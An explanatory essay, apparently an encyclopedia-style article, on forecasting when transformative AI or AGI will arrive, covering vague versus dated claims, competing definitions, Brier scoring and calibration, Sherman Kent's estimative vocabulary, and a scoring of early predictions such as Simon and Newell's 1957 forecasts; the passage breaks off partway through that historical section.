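# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive: vague claims, dated forecasts and their record

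## What a timeline claim must state before it can be checked

A timeline claim is a statement about when some level of artificial intelligence (AI), or some effect of it, will arrive. People have made such claims since the 1950s, about machines that match humans at intellectual work or machines that transform the economy or the course of history, whether or not they resemble a human mind. The claims range from offhand remarks by researchers and company founders to surveys of thousands of specialists, statistical models and forecasting websites. Governments and companies now plan around some of these dates, so it matters how accurate past claims have been. Many of them cannot be checked, because their wording left unclear what would count as being right.

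Holden Karnofsky's essay *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) contains both a vague claim and a dated claim about the same event. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that "we shouldn't be too surprised if transformative AI is developed soon". Shortly afterwards he put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If transformative AI has not arrived by January 2037, a reader still could not show that the first claim was wrong, because "soon" has no deadline and a person can be unsurprised by the prospect of something that never happens. For the 2036 forecast, the reader could at least record a probability, a deadline and an outcome.

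Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who co-led a multi-year forecasting study called the Good Judgment Project. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), he says that forecasts can be scored only if people attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames, as forecasting tournaments make them do. He contrasts this with the pundit who describes a vivid scenario without stating its conditions, time frame or likelihood, and so only appears to risk being wrong.

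The deadline looks like the easy part, and people leave it out all the time. Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in a passage of their book *Superforecasting* that Econlib (2015) reprinted, call a forecast without a time frame absurd, but they don't accuse the people who make one of bad faith. Speaker and audience usually share a rough idea of the period on the day. Years later that idea has faded and only the sentence remains. A relative date has a milder version of the same fault. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge caught it in his own work: Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, first predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, then recalled a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years already, and gave calendar years instead. Open Philanthropy did the same for a claim that Karnofsky had made in 2016, turning "within the next 20 years"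 into a chance of at least 10% by 2036. (That "at least" is a gap of its own. It excludes 5% but leaves open both 11% and 60%, which would earn very different scores.)

People object more to probabilities, since a number can look like false precision when the forecaster is guessing. But there is evidence that good forecasters' numbers are informative. In another passage on Econlib, Tetlock and Gardner describe a test by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who rounded forecasts from the tournament and scored them again. The "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants, lost accuracy even when she rounded to the nearest 5%. Ordinary forecasters lost little when she rounded to the nearest 20%. These questions were mostly about the next few months, so the result doesn't show that the same precision is meaningful in a forecast such as 37% for 2040.

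A timeline claim must also define the event it predicts. Resolution criteria are the rules, written before the outcome is known, for deciding whether a forecast came true. They are hard to write even for questions that close within months. One participant in Tetlock's tournament, commenting under the review on Econlib, recalled three questions whose answers nobody knew for sure at the time, including whether China would hold naval exercises beyond a certain area. All three resolved as "yes", but only after clarifying information came out. Karnofsky's dated claim is weakest on this point. He forecast something "PASTA-like enough to qualify", where PASTA is his term for AI that can automate the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, but he gave no test for what qualifies.

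### The events people forecast

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out that definition, and because it left so much to judgment he added a longer one with three alternatives, any of which would do:

- AI could perform, unaided, all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that people eventually credit with driving such a transition.
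- AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

He called the longer definition "far from precise" too, and pointed out that neither version strictly implies the other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) concerns what a system can do, regardless of its effect on the world. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) makes this distinction, associating transformative AI with the scale and speed of change and AGI with versatility and general problem-solving. AGI roughly means AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level, but writers set different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,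 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses "most economically valuable work" across a wide range of domains. It also lists stricter definitions, including one that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told AI researchers that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than workers. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 but gave full automation the same chance only by 2116, even though the two events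 look nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

The initials HLMI also travel badly. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a survey from 2019, they stand for *human-level* machine intelligence, and the bar is over 90% of economically relevant tasks, done better than the median person paid to do them. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Specialists mix these up. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the figures from Grace and colleagues, and elsewhere they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey question expressly excluded. (They had large language models draft most of the text and then checked it themselves; these two slips survived the checking.)

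The singularity is the most loosely defined target. In a 1960s passage that Vinge quotes, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities and designs still better machines, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and existing models of the future stop working. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it for a coming period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

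We can try the definitions on an imagined world in 2032. AI systems can do every job done at a computer, better than a person and at a fifth of the cost, but no robot can wire a house. The systems went on sale last month, and the economy looks much as it did a year ago.

| Target event | Has it arrived? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as most cognitive work at human level | Yes | Computer work covers most cognitive work |
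| HLMI, in the wording of Grace and colleagues | No | Wiring a house is a task |
| HLMI, in the wording of *Forecasting AI Progress* | Probably not | Well over a tenth of occupational tasks need hands |
| Full automation of labour | No | Electricians still beat machines at their occupation |
| Transformative AI, short definition | Not yet | No transition has happened |
| Transformative AI, long definition | Arguable | It turns on the share of wages that computer work earns, or on what people later credit with the transition |
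| Singularity, in Vinge's sense | Arguable | Being better at every desk job may or may not amount to superhuman intelligence |

In this world, a forecaster who had said "human-level AI by 2032" could claim to have been right, and a critic could deny it, even if they agreed on all the facts. The reverse mismatch is also possible. Karnofsky deliberately left room for AI that transforms the world through a few fields of science while still being worse than people at most other things, which would be transformative AI without AGI or HLMI.

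Sarma and colleagues suggest separating three dates: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects on society become measurable. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the gap for AI may be much shorter. Even so, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

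Some newer forecasts are based on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the things to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, the things to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on up and down the scale. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts. To score them one by one, people mostly use a measure from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that weather forecasters had been arguing about verification for more than half a century, in large part because they could not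 agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now bears his name, in the simple form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, codes the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the gap between that and the stated probability *p*:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. For example, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey collectively gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. That forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if HLMI doesn't arrive by then and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does, though a scorer still has to decide whether "by 2027" includes 2027. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

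When forecasts are scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who states 10% can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, where lower is better. If she rounds down to 0%, she can expect 0.10, and if she inflates her number to 30% to sound alarmed, she can expect 0.13.

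The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration misses. Suppose that thirty of a hundred questions resolve "yes". A forecaster who gives 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but her forecasts don't show readers which events are more likely. Another forecaster gives 10% to fifty of the questions, of which five resolve "yes", and 50% to the other fifty, of which twenty-five do. He is just as well calibrated, but he gets a better (lower) score of 0.17 because he has identified the likelier events.

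A single event can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable, and it can refute her only if she said 0% or 100%. Tetlock and Gardner give an example in The Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015). A prediction market put the chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare at 75%. When the court upheld the law, a New York Times journalist declared the forecast wrong. But the market had also given the law a 25% chance of surviving, and events with a 25% chance should happen about one time in four. A single event can still help compare two forecasters. If one gave it 60% and the other gave it 10%, and it happens, the evidence favours the first by six to one, though it doesn't show that events she gives 60% happen 60% of the time.

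A handful of events is too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten independent events will see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time, and will look overconfident through bad luck. With a hundred such forecasts, the count will usually land between about 61 and 79, a range narrow enough to reveal serious miscalibration. The events can be as different as an election and an epidemic, but they need to be reasonably independent, which is hard to achieve with AI forecasts. Twenty forecasts about what language models will do by 2028 may all succeed or fail together, depending on whether progress sped up or stalled, so they amount to fewer than twenty tests.

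### When the date passes and nothing has happened

Many AI forecasts give probabilities for a range of dates rather than for a single deadline. *F*(*t*) is the probability that the event happens by date *t*. If a forecaster in 2025 gives 10% by 2030, 25% by 2035 and 50% by 2045, her median date is 2045, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Then 2035 ends without the event. Assume she has learned nothing else that bears on the question. The 25% that she had placed on dates up to 2035 has gone, and the remaining 75% now has to serve as the whole. Half of 75 is 37.5, so her new median is the date by which the old curve had gathered another 37.5 points on top of the lost 25. In other words, it is the date at which her old cumulative probability was 62.5%. For the general case, let *t* be the date that has passed uneventfully and *m′* the new median. Half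 of the surviving probability must lie between them:

(*F*(*m′*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)) = 1/2

which rearranges to

*F*(*m′*) = (1 + *F*(*t*)) / 2

With *F*(*t*) = 0.25 this gives 0.625, as before. The calendar year depends on a part of the curve that her three published numbers don't specify. If she had given each year just after 2045 the same 2.5 percentage points as each year just before it, the old curve reaches 62.5% in 2050. If she had given those later years half as much, it reaches 62.5% in 2055. In the second case, ten years have passed and her median is still twenty years away, even though she made no mistake.

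Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, a tendency to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when the forecast is made, though they caution that the finding rests on a limited dataset. This pattern can be rational. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will give a median about twenty years away for as long as it fails to arrive. But if the 3.4% is right, the chance of going sixty years without AGI is only one in eight, so at some point a reasonable person would start to suspect that the yearly chance is lower.

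The simplest way to update a forecast after years without success is a classical rule for predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* years of failure, it gives a chance of success next year of 1/(*n* + 2) and a median wait of *n* + 1 more years. A forecaster who relied on it would move her median date two years later for every year without success. *Semi-informative Priors*, an Open Philanthropy report that Karnofsky summarises, extends this kind of reasoning to AGI. It uses how long people have tried (since 1956, by default), how much they have invested, and the fact that they had not succeeded by 2021. Its central estimates for the chance of AGI are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky thinks a few decades of failure are only weak evidence against success in the next few, because investment has grown so quickly that the coming decades could contain a large share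 of all the effort ever made. His own estimates are higher because he also considers evidence about AI itself.

So a forecaster who moves her median later after a quiet period is not necessarily making excuses. The move should be about as large as her earlier probability curve implied, and news should explain any further change. Readers can check this only if she published the whole curve, not just the median.

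A coherent forecaster's probability can change over time, but she should not expect it to rise or fall on average. Before 2035, the forecaster above gives a 50% chance to arrival by 2045. There is a 25% chance that she will see the event by 2035, which would raise her figure to 100%, and a 75% chance that she won't, which would lower it to one third. The average of those, 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3, is 0.5, her original figure. If she expects to hold a higher probability next year, on average, she ought to hold it now.

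A person who moves her date earlier after every new AI model, five years running, has probably been reacting too little each time. The news could have pointed the same way each year by chance, but if earlier and later revisions were equally likely, all five would go in the same direction only one time in sixteen. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates is also more suspicious than a run towards later ones, because quiet years by themselves push a median later. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over about five years, and they treat the agreement between methods as strengthening the signal. They may well be right, but the methods would also agree if all three had been slow to reflect the same developments. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives,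 which can lead to correlated errors.

### Why nobody can yet calibrate forecasts of AGI

Sarma and colleagues give two main reasons why these tools do not yet work directly on AGI forecasts. The first is that there are no resolved forecasts. AGI is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote in early 2026, and most older predictions were informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking.

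A forecast resolves when the event happens or when the deadline passes without it, and some forecasts have already resolved the second way. Good wrote, in the passage that Vinge quotes, that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That statement gives an event, a deadline and at least a lower bound on the probability, so it can be scored, and its Brier score is worse than 0.25. No forecast has yet resolved because the event happened. With only negative outcomes to score, a forecaster who said 0% every time would have the best possible score until the year the event happened.

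The second reason is that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues compare the question of whether an AI system will score above 90% by 2025 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with the question of when systems will reach human-level general intelligence. A forecaster can be well calibrated on questions like the first but not on questions like the second. They also cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. The disagreement doesn't show which side has poor judgment, which limits its value as evidence, but it leaves readers with no tested way to choose between forecasting experts and AI experts. According to the RAND paper, no empirical basis exists for weighting the two groups.

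They advise treating specific years as tentative and running more tournaments on intermediate milestones. Those tournaments could supply the dozens of scored outcomes needed to measure calibration. But to show that success on milestones predicts success on the date of AGI, someone will need to score the same people's long-range forecasts once they come due, on a target whose definition has not changed since the forecasts were made.

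## How readers understand "soon" and "serious possibility"

Forecasters who don't give a probability usually use a word or phrase instead. In a March 1951 National Intelligence Estimate (a joint assessment by several agencies for senior officials), US intelligence officers considered whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They wrote that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". They gave no probability, though they did specify both an event and a deadline, which many AI forecasters don't do.

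### What "serious possibility" meant in 1951

Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the text, the Board of National Estimates, told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after the text came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had worked on and agreed to the wording, the same question. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

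The misunderstanding inside the board worried him more than the one with the State Department. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in five months, and he began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the others.

No attack came in 1951. The member who had 20% in mind would have earned a Brier score of 0.04, Kent 0.42, and the member at 80% a poor 0.64. Nobody can score the sentence they all approved, because it gave no numerical probability. If the members had stated numbers, they would also have noticed that they disagreed before the outcome was known.

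Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to repair the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify or a reader could pick up. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands between impossibility and certainty, each with a margin. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. On that scale, Kent's own 65% would have come out as "an attack is probable", which is hard to mistake for long odds. (The bands don't quite meet: a forecaster who believes 15% has no word to use.)

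They kept "possible" out of the bands. Analysts were to save it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it with "serious", "distinct" or "barely". Kent's example is a race in which one horse has three legs. It's possible that this horse will win, but we know enough to quote odds against it, so we should. By the same rule, someone who cannot put odds on AGI by 2030 may call it possible and stop there. That is honest, though nobody can score it. Calling it "a very real possibility" would hint at odds she cannot estimate.

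*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the article by David Wark that followed Kent's essay in print, examined whether other people understood these words as Kent did. It reported a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency marked the percentage that each of 41 expressions conveyed to them. Sixty-three policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon answered a simplified version. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents came within ten percentage points of the most common answer.

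| Expression | Odds in Kent's table | Analysts' most common answer to Wark | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 93%, give or take 6 | 90% | 99% |
| Probable / probably | 75%, give or take 12 | 75% | 90% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | Not in the survey | |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20% | 85% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | Not in the survey | |
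| Possible / possibly | None, by design | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | Ruled out | 60% | 49% |

Readers agreed fairly well on the words that Kent wanted to keep, but not on "serious possibility". Answers for that phrase ranged from 25% to 95%, with two separate peaks among the analysts. Policy officers usually read lower odds into a word than analysts did, but not in this case, where their most common answer was 70%. The State Department readers of 1951 had taken the phrase to mean much less than 65%.

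Wark's test of agreement was lenient, however. "Probably" passed it easily even though answers ranged from 50% to 90%. He also ran the survey informally and warned that supervisors' attitudes or collusion within an office could have influenced the answers. People who dislike putting numbers on words probably didn't return the form.

### The dispute with the "poets"

Kent's table never became official. A few copies went up on office walls, some important people laughed at it, and he gave up on printing it at the back of every estimate. The most determined resistance came from colleagues he called "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself.

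The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general idea. Where the evidence could not support a word as definite as "probably", they liked phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which they thought had a flavour that would otherwise be lost. One of them told Kent that he was no mathematician and that his artificial definitions gave language a "bogus precision". Kent replied that the flavour was that of odds, and that a writer who wanted to suggest odds without stating them was fudging. But he conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that they will miss an exact meaning however carefully a writer states it. He wrote that he was "not reconciled" to this and deplored it.

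A failure ten years after the Yugoslav estimate suggests that readers can misunderstand even whether a vague phrase means good or bad odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, take the example from a history of the Bay of Pigs, the 1961 attempt by Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

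Unlike a numerical probability, a word like "probable" has to be defined, and the definition only helps readers who have it to hand. Different offices also used different definitions. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain".

Kent also collected expressions that people use to avoid giving an estimate. One was "I'd drop dead of surprise if", and he asked how unexpected an event would have to be to cause that much surprise. Karnofsky's milder remark that we "shouldn't be too surprised" by transformative AI also leaves the probability unclear, although he went on to give numbers.

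### Words for time

Wark's survey included two expressions of time. Two thirds of respondents took "next year or so" to mean one to two years, and the rest said one to three. They agreed less about "next few years", which 34% took to mean two to five years, 30% two to four, and 19% two to three. Both phrases contain a unit of time, but "soon" does not. An AI company's chief executive has used another phrase with a unit, "a few thousand days". If "few" means two to four, the most common answer in the survey, that is five and a half to eleven years.

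People can still use "soon" because the rest of the sentence helps them. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, studied the Dutch equivalents of vague words such as "soon", "recent" and "just". In two experiments, subjects read sentences about everyday acts and estimated, as a number, how much time lay between the act and the moment of speaking. They gave longer intervals for acts that people do less often and for acts that take longer. If John has just smoked a cigarette, he finished it minutes ago, but if he has just married, the wedding could have been last month.

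Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials*, followed this up in English. They told native speakers, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how well "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. The study covered six events (brushing teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a sabbatical, a year abroad and a marriage), four adverbials and seven elapsed times for each pairing. A hundred people rated each event, giving 16,800 ratings. All four adverbials ("just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago") refer to the past, so the data contain no direct evidence about "soon".

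The length of time that an adverbial such as "recently" covered depended on the event, but the curve of agreement over time kept much the same shape. Agreement that something had happened "recently" faded fastest for brushing teeth and slowest for marriage, and the other events came in the same order for every adverbial.

In a second paper on the same data, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, turned this into a two-step model. Let *t* be the time since the event and σ the event's own time scale, which they estimated from the ratings. The first step converts elapsed time into a position

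*x* = Φ(*t*/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The position starts at 0.5 when the event has only just happened and climbs towards 1 as the event recedes. The second step applies a curve that belongs to the adverbial and stays the same for every event. For "recently", the degree to which the word applies is

exp(−½((*x* − 0.45)/0.09)²)

The fitted σ is about 16 hours for brushing teeth, nine months for a vacation and nearly four and a half years for a marriage. After three months, *x* is 0.52 for the marriage, and "recently" applies to a degree of about 0.72 out of 1. For the vacation, *x* is 0.63 and "recently" applies to a degree of 0.14, while for brushing teeth the degree is zero.

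The model's predictions are rough, missing individual ratings by 0.20 on average. But fitting a separate curve to each of the 24 pairings of event and adverbial did no better overall. This supports the idea that an adverbial has one meaning and the event supplies the scale.

Kenneweg and colleagues chose the elapsed times for each event from their own experience, which weakens the design. For "just" and "recently", raters saw times from five minutes to a day for brushing teeth, and from four days to a year for marriage. Each questionnaire covered a single event, so raters may have adjusted what the words meant to fit the times they were shown. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch subjects produced their own numbers and showed the same pattern.

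If an event's usual frequency and duration set the scale for "soon", the word would seem to have no scale when applied to AGI, which has never happened. None of these experiments tested this inference. Readers have to borrow a scale from something else, perhaps new versions of a chatbot (months), the spread of electricity (decades) or the agricultural revolution (millennia), and "soon" doesn't indicate which one.

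People seem to cope well enough with events they know only through others. Most of the raters had presumably never taken a sabbatical, yet the model fits their answers about sabbaticals almost as well as their answers about birthdays. They knew roughly how long sabbaticals last because other people take them. A survey could test whether AGI is different by asking people to put a date on "soon" for a wedding, a new phone and AGI. If the inference is right, the answers for AGI should be the most scattered.

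### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose that in December 2021 someone says, "AGI will probably come soon," to three people who agree on what AGI is. A software engineer who thinks in product cycles takes this to mean a 60% chance within three years, an investor 75% within ten years, and a historian 90% within twenty. All three probabilities lie within the range that Wark's respondents gave for "probably".

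By December 2026, only the engineer's deadline has passed. If AGI had not arrived by December 2024, his reading has a Brier score of (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. The investor's deadline is December 2031 and the historian's is December 2041. If the engineer complains, the speaker can answer that she never meant three years, and nothing in her sentence contradicts that.

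If AGI arrives in 2038, the historian's reading scores 0.01, which is close to perfect, while the investor's scores 0.56. The same sentence would then be an excellent forecast or a bad one depending on the reading, and the speaker will presumably choose the historian's. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2041, the historian's reading scores 0.81, the worst of the three, but twenty years will have passed by then.

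The three readings are compatible, since one forecaster could give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2024, 75% by 2031 and 90% by 2041. So when two people say AGI is coming soon, or argue about whether it is, a listener can't tell from the word "soon" whether they agree.

### Do numbers feign precision?

Many intelligence professionals would say that numbers are worse than words for expressing probability. Friedman and colleagues quote a leading textbook in which Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and answers that the analyst is back to relying on gut feeling. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council declined to use numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

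This is partly a factual claim, and Mellers's rounding test is evidence against it for superforecasters. Rounding might even help other people, since many are overconfident and it would make their most extreme forecasts more moderate. Friedman and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, also used rounding to measure how much accuracy forecasts would lose if they were put into words. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015, on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands that match the ways officials express probability, moved each forecast to the middle of its band, and compared Brier scores before and after.

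Two bands represent phrases like "we believe", which suggest only that something is more likely than not. Three bands represent low, moderate and high confidence, and seven represent a full list of words from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows the average increase in Brier score, so higher numbers mean a greater loss of accuracy.

| Forecasters | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
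|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| People without training who worked alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are large partly because their errors were small to begin with. A forecaster who says 98% and is right scores 0.0004. Changing her forecast to 75%, the middle of the upper of two bands, raises her score to 0.0625. A few such cases can raise an average a lot, but the superforecasters' median loss with two bands was still 142%.

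The seven-band column partly supports the use of words. Most people lost very little accuracy from rounding, and with the word list that US intelligence officially recommended in 2015, the average loss across all forecasters was only 0.7%. Some of the precision at the extremes was also false: when forecasters who were not superforecasters gave probabilities below about 15% or above 85%, rounding slightly improved the typical score.

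Forecasts in words would probably lose more accuracy than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that every reader takes a word to mean exactly the middle of its band, but even the members of the Board of National Estimates disagreed about what a phrase of their own meant. Such disagreement adds to the loss from rounding. The forecasters in the tournament also typed in numbers, so Friedman and colleagues had no real verbal forecasts to compare.

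The results also suggest that Kent's poets could learn to give useful numbers. After accounting for overall forecasting skill, the researchers found that education, numeracy and thinking style barely predicted how finely a person could usefully divide the probability scale. People who worked in teams or had an hour of training in probability could divide it more finely. So could people who answered more questions, although the larger number of forecasts may simply have made their precision easier to detect.

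As with Mellers's test, the result may not apply to forecasts for 2040. Precision helped at both shorter and longer horizons, but the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed. A forecaster who worries about feigning precision can borrow Kent's format and say "about 30% by the end of 2040, give or take ten points". She claims no more knowledge than she would by saying "probably not soon", and others can score her forecast in January 2041.

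## Predictions from the 1950s to 2012 and the database built to score them

Most of the early predictions that people still quote gave a number of years, such as ten or twenty, and those deadlines passed long ago. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts twice for Open Philanthropy, and in the later review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he counts an imprecise forecast as true or false if every reasonable interpretation of it gives the same verdict. By that standard, some of the famous predictions failed, and others are still open to argument.

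### The Dartmouth proposal and four predictions for 1967

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester sought funding for a workshop on "artificial intelligence", a term their proposal introduced, at Dartmouth College the next summer. They expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance that summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The deadline was clear, but they didn't define "significant". Half a century later, McCarthy explained that the workshop had fallen short because "AI is harder than we thought" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016).

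Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the Dartmouth forecast wildly inaccurate, but they think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field's methods in 1965, was much closer to the truth, yet they conclude that the Dartmouth group would have seemed more credible than him by every reasonable measure.

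On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a speech at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it a few weeks later as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years.

They said that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. No computer was anywhere near that good by the end of 1967, so the prediction failed. Deep Blue, an IBM machine, won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov in May 1997, almost forty years after the speech. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short entry on encyclopedia.com, Simon acknowledged that he had been off by a factor of four. (The entry has him predicting victory over "a grand master", which is a much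 easier feat.)

Even in 1997, people disagreed about whether the predicted event had happened. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an internet mailing list, said that it arguably had. Crocker (1997) replied the same day that IBM had tuned Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship. The prediction missed its deadline either way, and the disagreement only affects how late it was.

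Simon and Newell also said that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The closest match Sullivan could think of was from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem. The program proved the theorem but did not discover it, because Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s. The prediction was about thirty years late if the proof alone counts, and later still if the computer also had to discover the theorem.

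Simon also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This prediction is hard to score as right or wrong. In the same speech, Simon mentioned that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had told him the result was "aesthetically interesting". If one judge counts as "critics" and "interesting" as "considerable value", the prediction had nearly come true before he made it. Forty years later, Sullivan could not think of any music that met the prediction and asked other members of the list for an example.

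Finally, they expected psychologists to express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about what such programs are like. To score this, someone would have to count the theories in psychology and decide which ones are about programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) carelessly cuts the prediction off at "qualitative statements". Without the missing words, the prediction would almost certainly come true, because many psychological theories were already qualitative statements.

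Besides these four, Simon made a prediction with no deadline. He said that "in a visible future" machines would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to. Conversable Economist judged in 2020 that we were still a considerable distance from that. But "a visible future" has no end date, so the claim has not become any more false since 1967.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, as Simon and Newell (1958) summarise his complaint in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*. Simon never accepted this. In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position. He could take that view partly because he had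 never given odds that they would come true within ten years. Had he given the chess prediction a 90% chance, its Brier score would have been 0.81.

Later forecasts of the same chess victory mostly erred in the other direction. In a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Muehlhauser describes a poll of participants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship on when a program would defeat the human champion. Thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, one named 1997, twenty-eight named years from 1998 to 2056, and one said never. People who simply extrapolated the steady improvement in chess programs got the date almost exactly right. Simon and Newell had no such trend to extrapolate in 1957.

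### "Within twenty years" and "within a generation"

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The deadline is 1980 or 1985, depending on the edition.

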